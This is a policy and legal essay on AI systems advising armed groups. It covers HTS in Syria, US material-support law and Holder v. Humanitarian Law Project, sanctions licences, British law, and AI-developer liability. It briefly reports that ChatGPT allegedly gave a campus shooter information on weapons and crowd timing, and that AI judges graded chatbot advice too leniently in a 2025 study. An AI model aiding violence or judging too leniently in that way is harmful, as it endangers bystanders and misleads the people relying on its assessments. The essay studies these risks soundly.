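Ford did not name the British organisation, but media reports later identified it as Inter Mediate, according to Ahram Online's *Delusions of Syria's rapid rehabilitation*. Jonathan Powell co-founded the charity and was its chief executive until 2 December 2024, six days before Assad fell. He left to become Britain's national security adviser. The National's *Britain's influence spreads through new Syria* (2025) reports only that Powell is "thought" to have had back-channel contact with HTS through the charity. HTS denied claims that he had met al-Sharaa in 2021, according to Porter's *Britain 'forged relationship' with HTS in Syria before Assad's fall* (2025).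 The Turkish outlet Harici, citing The National, says that two of the charity's senior staff went on to advise the presidential office in Damascus.

Inter Mediate's policy is not to comment publicly on its involvement in particular places. According to its annual report, it gave strategic guidance and negotiation training to governments and opposition groups in 2024–25, and some of its eleven funded projects were in the Middle East. A member of parliament asked whether the Foreign Office was funding an Inter Mediate office that assisted the Syrian president. In the written answer, *Syria* (Falconer, 2025), a minister confirmed that the Foreign Office funds the charity but would not discuss individual projects.

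The British government's own contact with HTS is better established. Richard Moore, then head of MI6, said in *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, Chief of SIS, 19 September 2025* that Britain had built a relationship with the group "a year or two" before it overthrew Assad, and that this had allowed the British government to return to Syria within weeks. The benefit he described was to British diplomacy, and he did not mention Inter Mediate. Nobody has published what strategic advice al-Sharaa received, if any, or shown that it affected what he did.

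Suppose al-Sharaa had asked an AI system in 2023 how to reassure religious minorities. If the system had judged the request by who was asking, its answer would have depended on the date and the country. Britain removed his group, HTS, from its terror list in October 2025 (The National, *UK removes Hayat Tahrir Al Sham from terror list*, 2025). The United States revoked the group's designation as a global terrorist organisation in August 2026 (Al-Monitor, *US removes Syria from state sponsor of terrorism list*, 2026). Even while the British ban was in force, ministers said it did not prevent them from dealing with the group (Falconer, *Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham*, 2025).

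His stated aims would have been little help either. After taking Damascus, al-Sharaa talked about reconciliation, disarmament and reunifying the country. The analyst Charles Lister, quoted in *What U.S. Diplomats Thought After Meeting Syria's Jihadist-Turned-Statesman Ahmad al-Sharaa* (Taddonio, 2025), said that al-Sharaa used all the phrases found in a textbook on political transition. An insincere leader with a good adviser might talk the same way as a sincere one. An American official who met him that December was impressed. The following March, violence on Syria's coast killed about 1,400 people, most of them civilians, and a UN inquiry found that members of government forces had taken part in massacres of Alawites, Assad's minority.

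Advice on reassuring minorities could have made HTS's fighters behave better when they captured Aleppo and Damascus. It could also have made those cities less willing to resist. Whether such advice would count as help with peace depends largely on how al-Sharaa governs, which nobody could have known in 2023.

Al-Sharaa also does not fit well into Stedman's theory, in which parties seeking total power do not change their goals, although a new leader may change the party. He had led HTS for seven years when it took Damascus, so a new leader cannot explain its more moderate language. Perhaps he never wanted total power, or he changed his mind, or he still wants it and has become better at hiding it. Members of Syria's minorities and the diplomats who have met him may reasonably disagree about which is true.

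### What an AI system can tell from the text

If the user is frank, a system can tell from the conversation whether the advice relies on violence and how specific it is. Considering what the opponent would do after reading a plan often shows whether the plan depends on deceiving them. Judging whether advice creates gains is harder because the system needs to know what each side values, and users usually describe only their own side.

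A system needs outside knowledge to judge identity, real aims and likely harm. Some of it is public, and a system with web search can check who controls a border crossing, whether a ceasefire is in force and whether a group is still on a terrorist list. It should look these facts up each time because its training data may be out of date. But web search will rarely reveal whether an anonymous user is really a mediator, or whether a commander has buried his heavy weapons. The system can ask, which lets honest users explain and may lead dishonest ones to contradict themselves, but it cannot verify answers that are consistent.

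Models may also apply the criteria badly. Bussemaker and Freeman considered using AI models to score the chatbots' advice in their 2025 test, but in pilots the models consistently scored too generously, even when told to follow the scoring criteria carefully. Today's models may be better judges, and scoring a chatbot's advice too generously is different from judging a militia's request too leniently. A developer could test for leniency by giving a model pairs of requests that differ in one detail, such as the request to prolong talks with and without the mention of recruits, and comparing its judgements with those of experienced mediators.

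## United States law on material support and its exceptions for peacebuilding

United States law avoids most of these difficulties because liability depends on who receives the help. Once the Secretary of State lists a group as a foreign terrorist organisation, an American who teaches its leaders to draft a ceasefire can go to prison, even if the teacher wants peace and the lesson leads to no violence. Teaching an unlisted group to do this is usually legal, even if the group has killed just as many people.

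### Two sets of rules

Two sets of rules restrict help to designated groups, and people often confuse them. Section 2339B of title 18 of the US Code makes material support a crime, which the Justice Department prosecutes. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) separately administers economic sanctions, mostly under a 1977 law on emergency powers. Sanctions freeze a party's property and forbid Americans from dealing with that party, including by sending money or providing services.

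| | Criminal ban (section 2339B) | Treasury sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Who is off limits | Groups on the list of foreign terrorist organisations | Listed terrorists, but also drug traffickers, foreign officials, companies and others |
| What the helper must know | That the group is on the list or has engaged in terrorism | Nothing, for a civil fine; a criminal conviction requires a wilful breach |
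| Longest sentence | 20 years, or life if someone dies as a result | 20 years |
| Who can permit help | The Secretary of State, with the Attorney General's agreement, and only for some kinds of help | OFAC, through a general licence for anyone who meets its terms or a specific licence for one applicant |

A group can be under sanctions without being on the State Department's terrorist list. In October 2012, the Treasury imposed sanctions on MS-13, a gang that began in Los Angeles and spread to Central America, but the State Department did not add it to the list until February 2025. Between those dates, an American who taught its leaders to negotiate would have risked a penalty for breaking sanctions, but not a charge under section 2339B.

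A neighbouring provision, section 2339A, covers help to anyone, listed or not, but only if the helper knows or intends that it will be used for certain violent crimes. This requirement is closer to what most people would expect of a law against helping terrorists.

### The offence and its definitions

Under the U.S. Code's *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations*, a person commits the offence by

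- providing material support or resources, or attempting or conspiring to do so;
- to a designated foreign terrorist organisation;
- while knowing that the group is designated, or that it engages or has engaged in terrorism.

Prosecutors do not have to show that the helper wanted violence or that the help contributed to any. Congress set the ordinary maximum prison term at 10 years when it passed the law in 1996, then raised it to 15 years in 2001 and 20 in 2015.

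Material support means any property or service, including money, lodging, transport, weapons, training and expert advice. The definition excludes only medicine and religious materials, and it sets no minimum amount. The U.S. Code defines training as teaching "designed to impart a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge", and expert advice as advice that comes from "scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge".

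Neither definition depends on how dangerous the knowledge is. A lecture on why ceasefires collapse probably conveys general knowledge, while a workshop on writing a monitoring clause is training, even though it may do more for peace. The rebel commander's question about keeping his allies together before the talks is harder to classify. Much of a good answer is common sense, but a professional mediator giving the same answer might be drawing on specialised knowledge.

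The ban applies to Americans wherever they are. A US court can also try a foreigner for support provided entirely abroad if that person is later found in the United States. In theory, a Norwegian mediator who coached a designated group's delegation in Oslo could be arrested while changing planes in New York.

The Secretary of State can approve training, expert advice or personnel if the Attorney General agrees and the support could not be used for terrorist activity. This is the closest thing in section 2339B to an exception for peacebuilding, but it is narrow. It does not mention lodging, transport or other services, so a trainer with approval to teach might still face legal risk over who pays for the participants' hotel. It also sets no deadline for a decision, which is a problem when talks are only weeks away.

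### What the Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach

The leading case on such advice is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The plaintiffs sued in 1998, a year after the State Department included the PKK and the Tamil Tigers in the first 30 groups on its list of foreign terrorist organisations. They were the Humanitarian Law Project; its president, Ralph Fertig, a retired administrative law judge; a Tamil doctor; and five Tamil organisations. They had supported the two groups before the ban and wanted to resume.

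Fertig and his organisation wanted to train PKK members to use international law to resolve disputes peacefully, teach them to petition the United Nations, and campaign for Kurds in Turkey. The Tamil plaintiffs wanted to help the Tigers claim aid after the 2004 tsunami, offer them legal expertise in negotiating peace with Sri Lanka's government, and campaign for Tamils.

Sri Lanka's army had destroyed the Tigers by the time the case reached the Supreme Court, so the Court treated the help with their aid claims and peace negotiations as moot. Devex's *Do US counterterrorism laws undermine peacebuilding* describes the decision as barring conflict-resolution training for both groups, but only the PKK's training was still at issue. The Court never decided whether Congress may punish someone for helping a designated group negotiate a particular peace agreement, though its reasoning suggests that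 it would have said yes.

Lower courts had found terms such as "training" too vague, and Congress responded in 2004 by adding definitions. The Supreme Court held that the terms clearly covered the teaching these plaintiffs planned, and all nine justices agreed that the law was not too vague. The plaintiffs had asked whether a geography course would count as training, but Chief Justice John Roberts rejected the example because they did not plan to teach one.

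On free speech, Roberts rejected the government's argument that the law restricted only conduct, because Fertig wanted to talk to the PKK and whether the law allowed it depended on what he said. The Court therefore applied a stricter test than it uses for rules about conduct, but it upheld the ban by six votes to three.

### The majority's reasons and Breyer's replies

Roberts first argued that support for peaceful activities frees resources for violent ones. This is true of money, because a group that receives $20,000 for a clinic can spend $20,000 of its own on rifles. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, saw no obvious way that lessons on petitioning the United Nations could do the same. Either could be right, depending on what the group would have done without the lessons. Free lessons would release $20,000 if the PKK had been about to pay a lawyer that much to write its petition, but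 nothing if it had no such plan.

The majority's second argument was that outside help may make a group look legitimate, and so help it last longer, recruit more fighters and raise more money. Breyer replied that independent campaigning probably confers more legitimacy than a private class, yet the law permits it. He also relied on cases about the American Communist Party, pointing out that people could lawfully join the party to pursue its peaceful aims, even though their membership made it look more legitimate. Cole (2013), who argued for the plaintiffs in this case, recalls in *The First Amendment's Borders* that the Court struggled in the 1950s and 1960s with whether states could punish speech or association that might further a violent organisation's ends, and eventually protected even advocacy of force.

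Roberts also argued that the PKK might use negotiations to buy time, or use its knowledge of international law to "threaten, manipulate, and disrupt". Breyer objected that neither Congress nor the government had made this argument, and that anyone could misuse almost any lesson. The evidence from the PKK and the Tigers on buying time is mixed, and a delegation can stall without legal training.

The lessons on petitioning the United Nations raised a narrower dispute. The majority thought that the "relief" the PKK would learn to request could include money, which it might spend on weapons. Citing the plaintiffs' own filings, Breyer said they had meant recognition under the Geneva Conventions, the treaties on conduct in war. If he read the record correctly, the majority's objection did not apply to what the plaintiffs had proposed.

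The last argument concerned allies. Roberts wrote that Turkey, a NATO member fighting the PKK, would react sharply if Americans helped the group, whatever their purpose. Breyer accepted that the government knew more than judges about relations with Turkey, but denied that an ally's displeasure could justify punishing speech. The argument also depends on which ally is involved and when. Colombia's government wanted peace talks with the FARC, yet the United States kept the FARC on the list until late 2021, five years after the peace agreement. An American who trained FARC negotiators during those talks would have been helping a process that Colombia's government had started.

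### What evidence the Court had

Most of these arguments are empirical, apart from the moral claim that nobody should help killers, which the U.S. Supreme Court majority did not need for its decision. The Court said that whether terrorist groups keep their lawful activities separate from their violence is an empirical question. Researchers could also try to find out whether training saves a group money, brings it recruits or prolongs its wars.

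The majority had little direct evidence on this point. It cited a finding by Congress that "any contribution" to such groups helps their crimes, a book on how Hamas uses charities to support its violence, another book describing a PKK ceasefire that ended in renewed fighting, and an affidavit by Kenneth McKune, a State Department official. McKune said that groups had diverted charitable donations to buy arms, and that supporters' help was highly likely to aid violence eventually. Breyer noted that the affidavit's specific claims concerned funds, financing and goods.

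The example closest to the training was a refugee camp in northern Iraq that the United Nations had to close because the PKK had taken control of it. Roberts suggested that lessons on working with the UN could have helped the PKK exploit the camp. In its teaching notes on the case, the ICRC asks whether training might instead have led fighters to respect the camp's neutrality, because they would have understood its purpose. Nobody had trained the PKK and then observed what it did, so the example can't show which effect training would have had.

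Roberts did not claim to have proof. He wrote that the government need not "conclusively link all the pieces in the puzzle" when trying to prevent attacks, because information about secret organisations is scarce. This is a reasonable point about who should decide when the answer is unknown, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and someone weighing the value of peace training outside a courtroom has no duty to defer to Congress.

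Breyer would have required proof that a person offering such speech intended to help terrorism, or knew that the speech was significantly likely to do so. Fertig would probably have been safe under that test, while someone who coached a group to prolong talks until its recruits finished training would not. The majority's rule treats both teachers alike, though it is easier to apply because checking a list is much simpler than proving what a teacher knew.

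### Coordinated and independent speech

The ruling left Americans free to say anything they like about a designated group, and even to join it. The ban covers only support given to the group, directed by it or coordinated with it. Fertig could write an article urging the United Nations to hear the PKK's case, as long as he did not write it on the PKK's instructions. He could also publish a handbook on peace negotiations that any PKK commander might read, but he could not teach it to PKK members.

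Breyer thought this line unworkable for teaching, because nobody can arrange a class without coordinating with the students. At oral argument, the government said the ban would stop a lawyer from filing a brief for a designated group, even in the Supreme Court. The plaintiffs asked how much contact amounts to coordination, and whether contact through an intermediary is treated differently. Roberts declined to say, because the plaintiffs had not described their plans precisely enough. Mediators therefore still don't know when carrying a message between two sides counts as coordination.

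The line is also a poor measure of harm, because a widely read handbook could help a hundred commanders and a private class only twenty. The line is meant to leave room for public debate, and it largely does. The Court declined to approve the same ban on helping domestic organisations.

### Effects on mediators

In Devex's *No tea for terrorists*, Liz Hume, a former official at the US Agency for International Development, recalled colleagues telling her that even having tea with a terrorist would count as material support. She in turn warned partner organisations in Sri Lanka not to speak to the Tamil Tigers at all, because she did not want to go to jail for it.

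This was more cautious than the position the government later took before the Supreme Court, that Americans may meet members of designated groups for lawful discussion. The caution is still understandable. The law counts property as support and sets no minimum amount, so even a cup of tea could qualify, and a discussion of a ceasefire can easily turn into advice on one. Lawyers also have a reason to advise organisations to stay away, since they will not be blamed if a war lasts longer as a result.

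The government does not appear to have charged any peacebuilding organisation for teaching negotiation, although it told the Court that it had charged about 150 people under section 2339B by 2010, several of them under the terms at issue. Civil claims can still be costly. In 2018 Norwegian People's Aid paid about $2 million to settle a US claim under a law against defrauding the government. To obtain an American grant, it had certified that it did not support designated groups, but a youth democracy project it ran in Gaza without American money had included people linked to such groups.

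*Preventing Peace*, a paper that calls for changes to the law, says that the law's effect on peacebuilding programmes has led to missed chances to reduce violence, and that Congress has not updated the statute since the 2010 ruling. The claim about missed chances is hard to verify, as claims about uplift are, because nobody can observe the talks that would have taken place under a different law. Organisations that want the law changed also have a reason to emphasise its harms. Their accounts are good evidence that mediators stayed away, but weaker evidence that wars lasted longer.

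American mediators could work with the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, a rebel movement in Mindanao in the Philippines, because the United States never designated it a terrorist organization. In 2003 the State Department asked the United States Institute of Peace to help with the movement's talks with the government, and the institute's staff worked on them for about four years. The two sides signed a peace agreement in 2014. Other mediators contributed more to the final agreement, so American help may not have been decisive. Mediators who gave similar help to a designated group would have needed the Secretary of State's approval or risked prison.

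The terrorist label can also obstruct talks independently of the criminal ban. In *Proscribing Peace* (2021), Sophie Haspeslagh argued that Colombia's government had to stop describing the FARC as terrorists before negotiations could begin. Changing the law on expert advice would not have removed that obstacle, which came from how the government justified its war to the public.

### The Treasury licences of December 2022

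Sanctions have become more permissive than the criminal ban. On 9 December 2022, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2664, which created an exception for humanitarian aid across UN asset freezes. *Treasury Department Implements Security Council Resolution Establishing a Humanitarian Carveout* explains that such exceptions had previously been ad hoc, with standing ones only for Somalia, Afghanistan and Haiti. The United States and Ireland led work on the resolution, according to Steptoe's *US Treasury Implements Humanitarian Authorizations Across Sanctions Programs*, and the Treasury put it into American rules less than two weeks after its adoption.

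The Treasury went further than the resolution, which concerned humanitarian assistance and basic human needs. OFAC (2022) added a general licence for non-governmental organisations to 29 sets of sanctions rules, including those on terrorists, drug traffickers and transnational criminal organisations. Besides aid, education and democracy-building, it covers disarmament programmes and "peacebuilding, conflict prevention, and conflict resolution programs". An American charity can therefore run a workshop for a sanctioned group's negotiators without breaking sanctions, if

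- the workshop is non-commercial and designed to directly benefit civilians;
- everything the charity does for the group is ordinarily part of such work and necessary to it; and
- the charity does not send the group money, apart from payments such as taxes, permits and utility bills.

OFAC considers applications for humanitarian work outside these terms case by case. The licence would probably not cover a freelance mediator who charged a fee, or a workshop that was meant to help a group win more seats in parliament and benefited no one else.

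The licence may not protect the charity from prosecution under section 2339B. A note under each version states that the licence does not relieve anyone from complying with other laws, which include section 2339B. The wording of that section also suggests this. Its paragraph requiring banks to hold a designated group's money includes the phrase "except as authorized by" the Secretary of the Treasury, but its paragraph banning material support has no such phrase. The Secretary of State has the power to approve training and expert advice.

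A licence under one of the 29 sets, the Foreign Terrorist Organizations Sanctions Regulations, permits only what those regulations would otherwise forbid. A charity might reasonably assume that it covers everything in section 2339B, because of the regulations' title and because they rest partly on that section. A defendant could still argue that the government should not prosecute work it had publicly encouraged, and a jury might sympathise, but a cautious charity would not want to be the first to rely on that argument.

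Hall writes in *New OFAC Licenses Facilitate Humanitarian Transfers* that the State Department cannot license charities' work as the Treasury can, so charities that must deal with a designated group still risk prosecution. Hall slightly overstates this, because the State Department can approve training and advice, but that power is much narrower than the Treasury's. Just Security's *The Treasury Department's Material Support Carveouts Are a Welcomed First Step* argues that only Congress can provide a lasting solution.

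The Treasury tried to clarify the licences in OFAC's *Supplemental Guidance for the Provision of Humanitarian Assistance* (2023). The Charity & Security Network, which represents non-profit organisations, objects that the guidance lacks the "force of law" and does not give banks enough assurance to stop refusing charities' business. The licences do have legal force, but only within sanctions law. They are most useful to peacebuilding organisations that work with sanctioned people or groups not on the terrorist list, because section 2339B does not apply to them and the licence removes most of the risk.

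### Cartels and gangs

The State Department has made that category smaller by listing criminal groups since February 2025. The first eight were Tren de Aragua, MS-13, the Sinaloa, Jalisco, Gulf and Northeast cartels, La Nueva Familia Michoacana and Cárteles Unidos. It has since added many more, including Viv Ansanm in Haiti. People who negotiate with these groups, or train others to do so, now face a criminal ban, whereas before they faced sanctions at most.

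In February 2024, four Catholic bishops met cartel leaders in the Mexican state of Guerrero to seek a truce. A year later, the United States designated La Nueva Familia Michoacana, one of the main groups fighting there, a foreign terrorist organization. If bishops met the group now to ask for a truce, the conversation alone would probably not be material support. But drafting the cartel's proposals at its request might count as a service, which is a form of material support, and the bishops could be arrested if they entered the United States. An American who advised only the bishops would not be helping the cartel unless the bishops had agreed to act for it.

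The designations also made the law relevant to work in American neighbourhoods. MS-13 has members in several US cities, where outreach workers try to prevent shootings by talking to gang members. Helping one young man leave the gang is surely not material support, but teaching two local leaders to settle disputes without killing each other could be, because it gives them a specific skill they would use on the gang's behalf. In 2010 the Supreme Court declined to say that Congress could apply the ban to domestic organisations. MS-13 began in Los Angeles, so it would be a natural test of what counts as foreign.

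The Court's arguments fit cartels less well than the PKK. A cartel that earns billions of dollars from drugs hardly needs the savings from free legal help to buy weapons, and it does not depend on donations from sympathisers who think it respectable. Mexico's government, the ally most affected, opposed the designations as a threat to its sovereignty. The concern about buying time remains plausible, since a gang may use a truce to reorganise. But the bishops of Guerrero were trying to stop killings, and the risk that a truce is insincere seems a weak reason to let the killings continue.

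### Speech to sanctioned officials of the International Criminal Court

Courts have been less deferential when the government used sanctions to restrict advice to people who are not terrorists. In February 2025 President Donald Trump ordered sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for war crimes and genocide, because of its investigations of American and Israeli personnel. The order sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, and barred Americans from providing services to him.

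Two American human rights advocates, Matthew Smith and Akila Radhakrishnan, sued in Maine over the order against the International Criminal Court (ICC). Smith had given the ICC prosecutor's office evidence of atrocities against the Rohingya in Myanmar, and Radhakrishnan had advised it on crimes against women in Afghanistan. In July 2025 Judge Nancy Torresen blocked the government from enforcing the order against them while the case continued. She found that it probably violated the First Amendment, because it banned speech that helped the prosecutor with any investigation, including those unrelated to the United States or its allies. A federal judge in New York had reached a similar result in January 2021 over an earlier order against the ICC.

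Torresen found that a ban on all advice to Khan went too far because the government's reason for restricting it covered only part of his work. In 2010 the Supreme Court had accepted that any support for the PKK helped its violence, so it treated none of that support as harmless. Much therefore depends on whether a group's peaceful activities can be separated from its violent ones, a factual question on which the Court had little evidence. Torresen's decision does not permit mediators to advise designated groups, because it concerned sanctions on court officials, and the 2010 ruling still governs the criminal ban on material support.

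### The British rule on meetings

The United Kingdom also bans groups by name, but it leaves more explicit room for mediation. Under section 12 of the Terrorism Act 2000, a person can face up to 14 years in prison for inviting support for a banned organisation or arranging a meeting to further its activities. Arranging a meeting that a member will address is also an offence, but the organiser of a private meeting has a defence if they can prove they had no reasonable cause to believe the member's speech would support the group or further its activities.

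Home Office guidance gives a meeting designed to encourage a banned group to join a peace process as an example of a "genuinely benign" meeting. British law is closer here to Breyer's approach than to the majority's, because the organiser's liability depends partly on what they could expect the meeting to do. It also has no exact equivalent of the American ban on expert advice.

British mediators still cannot be certain they are safe from prosecution. The guidance is not law, and a meeting that persuades a group to negotiate may also further the group's activities, which include negotiating. Prosecutors need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions to bring such a case, so a charge against a well-known mediation charity is unlikely. A small diaspora association that invited a PKK member to discuss disarmament would have the same legal defence but fewer government contacts to vouch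 for it.

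## What the law means for AI companies

A mediator who coaches a designated group has usually met its leaders, but an AI company may serve them without knowing it, because they are a handful among many millions of users and no employee reads most conversations. No court appears to have applied the material support law to an AI developer, and no prosecutor appears to have charged one under it. The Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek writes in *The Long Online Shadow of the Material Support Law* that, as of March 2025, no court had faced even the older question of whether a social media company breaks this law by letting a designated group keep an account.

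Companies can commit the offence. In 2022 the French cement maker Lafarge pleaded guilty to conspiring to support Islamic State and another designated group, and agreed to pay about $778 million. But Lafarge's managers had negotiated payments to keep a factory in Syria running, so they knew whom they were dealing with.

### The commander's question

Suppose the rebel commander who wants to keep his allies together before the talks belongs to a designated group and asks an American company's chatbot for help. A prosecutor would have to show that the company provided material support to the group and did so with the knowledge the law requires.

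Support is probably the easier part to prove. The law covers any service, so a prosecutor could call the account itself a service, regardless of what the chatbot wrote. Officials enforcing sanctions have interpreted "service" broadly. According to Douek, the Treasury told a non-profit in 2022 that letting sanctioned people speak at its events would provide them with a service. The Treasury withdrew that interpretation when it settled the non-profit's lawsuit.

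The answer might also count as expert advice even though no expert works on it, since a model trained on negotiation textbooks could draw on specialised knowledge. A defence lawyer would say that the answer contains only general knowledge, available in any library. That argument is stronger for a list of reasons why coalitions collapse than for a plan for what to offer each of the commander's five allies.

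The distinction between independent and coordinated speech in the Supreme Court's 2010 Humanitarian Law Project ruling also matters. An open-weight model resembles a published handbook, since the developer gives everyone the same files and takes no part in what a group does with them. A chatbot that runs on the company's own computers is more like a private class, because it answers a commander's request with text written for him.

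A program can't be a defendant, so someone else must be the provider of its answers. *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) explains that criminal law looks at the human developer's state of mind. It is less clear who provides the answer when a start-up builds an app on another company's model. The start-up has the customer's details, while the model's developer generates the text and may see only the start-up's account.

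### What the company must know

Knowledge would be much harder to prove. Under the elements listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Material Support*, the company must know both that it is helping the group and what the group is. Any AI company knows what Islamic State is, but it may not know that a particular account belongs to the group.

Courts usually attribute knowledge to a company through its employees. If a commander types the name of the armed group and no employee reads it, a court may find that the company stored the statement without knowing what it said. A prosecutor might argue that software built to scan messages for signs of terrorism reads them on the company's behalf, but that argument would be new to most courts. The prosecutor's case is much stronger if the software flags the account, an employee concludes that the user really is a commander, and the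 company leaves the account open. If the employee can't tell whether the user is a commander, a novelist or a bored teenager, the company has only a suspicion.

A company can't protect itself by refusing to look, because courts can treat defendants as if they knew the truth when they strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided confirming it. Former Boko Haram members named specific AI systems in Juelich's study, which appeared in July 2026. Since then, the developers of those systems have had reason to think the group used them, though perhaps not to know which accounts it used. Lawyers could disagree about whether this general awareness is enough.

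The Treasury can fine a company for breaking sanctions even if the company didn't know it was breaking them. Sanctions law exempts information such as books and films, but under many of the Treasury's rules the exemption doesn't cover material that does not yet exist when the parties make their deal. A finished handbook on negotiation would therefore normally be exempt, but an answer that a chatbot writes on request might not be.

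### Twitter v. Taamneh

The best precedent for AI companies is a civil case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*. In January 2017 an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under the Anti-Terrorism Act, which lets victims claim damages from anyone who aids and abets an attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". They argued that the companies' recommendation software had brought Islamic State material to interested users, and that the companies had known for years that the group used their services. In May 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim.

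The justices accepted that the companies knew in general that Islamic State was among their users. But the companies had treated it like everyone else, and the plaintiffs did not allege that the gunman had used the platforms to plan the attack. The Court weighed knowledge and assistance together, so a defendant who helped a little is liable only if there is stronger evidence that they meant to help. It took this framework from a 1983 ruling against a burglar's partner. She was liable for a murder she knew nothing about, because she kept his books, banked buyers' cheques in her own name and falsified tax records.

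A chatbot gives more help than a platform does, although an AI company could say that it, too, offers one service to everybody. Twitter's software showed people posts that somebody else had written, whereas a chatbot can work out what to do about the commander's five allies and write the plan. A chatbot is open to everybody, as a telephone service is, but its advice is as specific as a consultant's. Unlike a telephone company whose callers plot something, a consultant who helps them plot it may be responsible.

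The company would have another defence for strategic advice. Victims must connect the assistance to the attack that injured them, which would be hard for advice on sharing out cabinet posts and much easier for advice on where crowds gather. Crowell & Moring's *SCOTUS Rejects Claims that Twitter, Google, and Others Aided and Abetted International* (2023) highlights the Court's warning that the factors it used are not "inflexible codes", so it is hard to predict how judges would apply them to a new technology.

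The ruling may not help against a criminal charge. Douek writes that it gives "little guidance" on the material support law, because the Court relied mainly on the platforms' lack of intent to help Islamic State, and section 2339B does not require that intent. She still thinks applying the section to a company that merely lets a designated group use a generally available service would be unconstitutional. Douek cites a broader reading by another law professor, Alexander Tsesis, who argues that the statute's plain wording covers platforms that refuse to take down terrorist advocacy. David Cole, who represented the Humanitarian Law Project, warned in 2012 that the Supreme Court's reasoning might make a platform guilty just for letting a designated group keep an account.

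### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. It bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Lawyers for victims of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University argue that ChatGPT's answers fall outside this protection because OpenAI is not a passive store of other people's information, according to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*.

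The wording of Section 230 weakens AI companies' claim to immunity, because anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information counts as its provider. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the section, have also said that it does not cover generative AI. A company could reply that a model recombines other people's writing in response to a user's prompt, much as a search engine assembles extracts from websites. This argument is plausible when a chatbot summarises a web page, but less so when it drafts a rebel group's ultimatum.

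In the nearest appeals court ruling, *Gonzalez v. Google* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not block claims that Google had supported Islamic State by sharing advertising revenue with it, although the claims failed for other reasons. The Supreme Court set that judgment aside in 2023 without deciding what Section 230 covers.

Section 230 would not protect a company from a federal charge of material support, because it does not limit federal criminal law. The exception for federal criminal law does not mention state crimes, so Section 230 could matter more in a state prosecution.

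Companies can also argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers as speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in a shooting at Florida State is contesting this. Companies can argue that developers choose how a model should respond, as editors choose what a newspaper prints. They can also cite readers' right to receive speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court relied on that right to strike down a rule that made Americans ask the Post Office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. But nobody at the company chose the wording of any particular answer, so a harmful one may look more like a faulty product than an opinion. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, said she was not yet prepared to hold that its output was speech.

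A company could lose even if its chatbot's answers are speech, as Ralph Fertig lost his case over lessons for the PKK. The company would have to show that its position differs from Fertig's, perhaps because he chose his students while nearly anyone can use a chatbot.

### Florida's investigation and the shooting cases

The closest current legal test involves a lone gunman. After a shooting killed two people at Florida State in April 2025, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. He alleges that ChatGPT gave the suspect information about weapons and about when and where on campus he would find more people. Under Florida law, someone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it.

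In May 2026, Ramsden and Loring called Uthmeier's investigation of OpenAI one of the first public attempts by a US state to explore an AI developer's criminal liability for violence. They expect intent to be the main obstacle, since prosecutors would have to show that OpenAI knew criminal use was likely or consciously ignored clear risks. Uthmeier's subpoena demands two years of policies and training materials on users' threats, and policies on reporting crimes to the police. Ramsden and Loring think he is looking for a record like the one in a New Mexico case against Meta. The evidence in that case was that Meta had been warned repeatedly of harm to children and kept the design choices that contributed to it. But that was a civil case, which is easier to prove than a criminal one.

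The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, followed on 1 June. The civil suit accuses the company of negligence and of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety. In September a federal judge returned it to state court (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). Later that month Attorney General Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it would work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

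Uthmeier has also called for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI aids or abets crimes (WFSU News, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026). He may therefore doubt that existing law is enough. As of early December 2026, Florida does not appear to have charged OpenAI or obtained the injunction.

Victims have sued separately. In one case over the Florida State shooting, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime* (DeBois, 2026) describes another lawsuit, brought by an injured survivor.

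Other lawsuits concern Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in February 2026. Victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies having the duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. The company also says that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times. OpenAI's motion to dismiss was still pending in early December.

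OpenAI can present those refusals as proof that its safeguards worked, while the plaintiffs can say that 1,800 refusals should have alerted the company. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, and that staff discussed calling the police but decided not to. OpenAI says Van Rootselaar was using ChatGPT again that autumn, so closing a commander's account might not keep him out for long either.

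None of these cases involves a designated group or strategic advice, but they could affect companies that serve such a group. In *Taamneh*, the Court said that the complaint about platforms failing to remove Islamic State might have been stronger if a separate duty had required them to remove it. If a court decides that AI companies must report or cut off dangerous users, victims of terrorism could cite that duty. Companies would also have to watch users more closely, and would therefore learn more about which accounts belong to armed groups.

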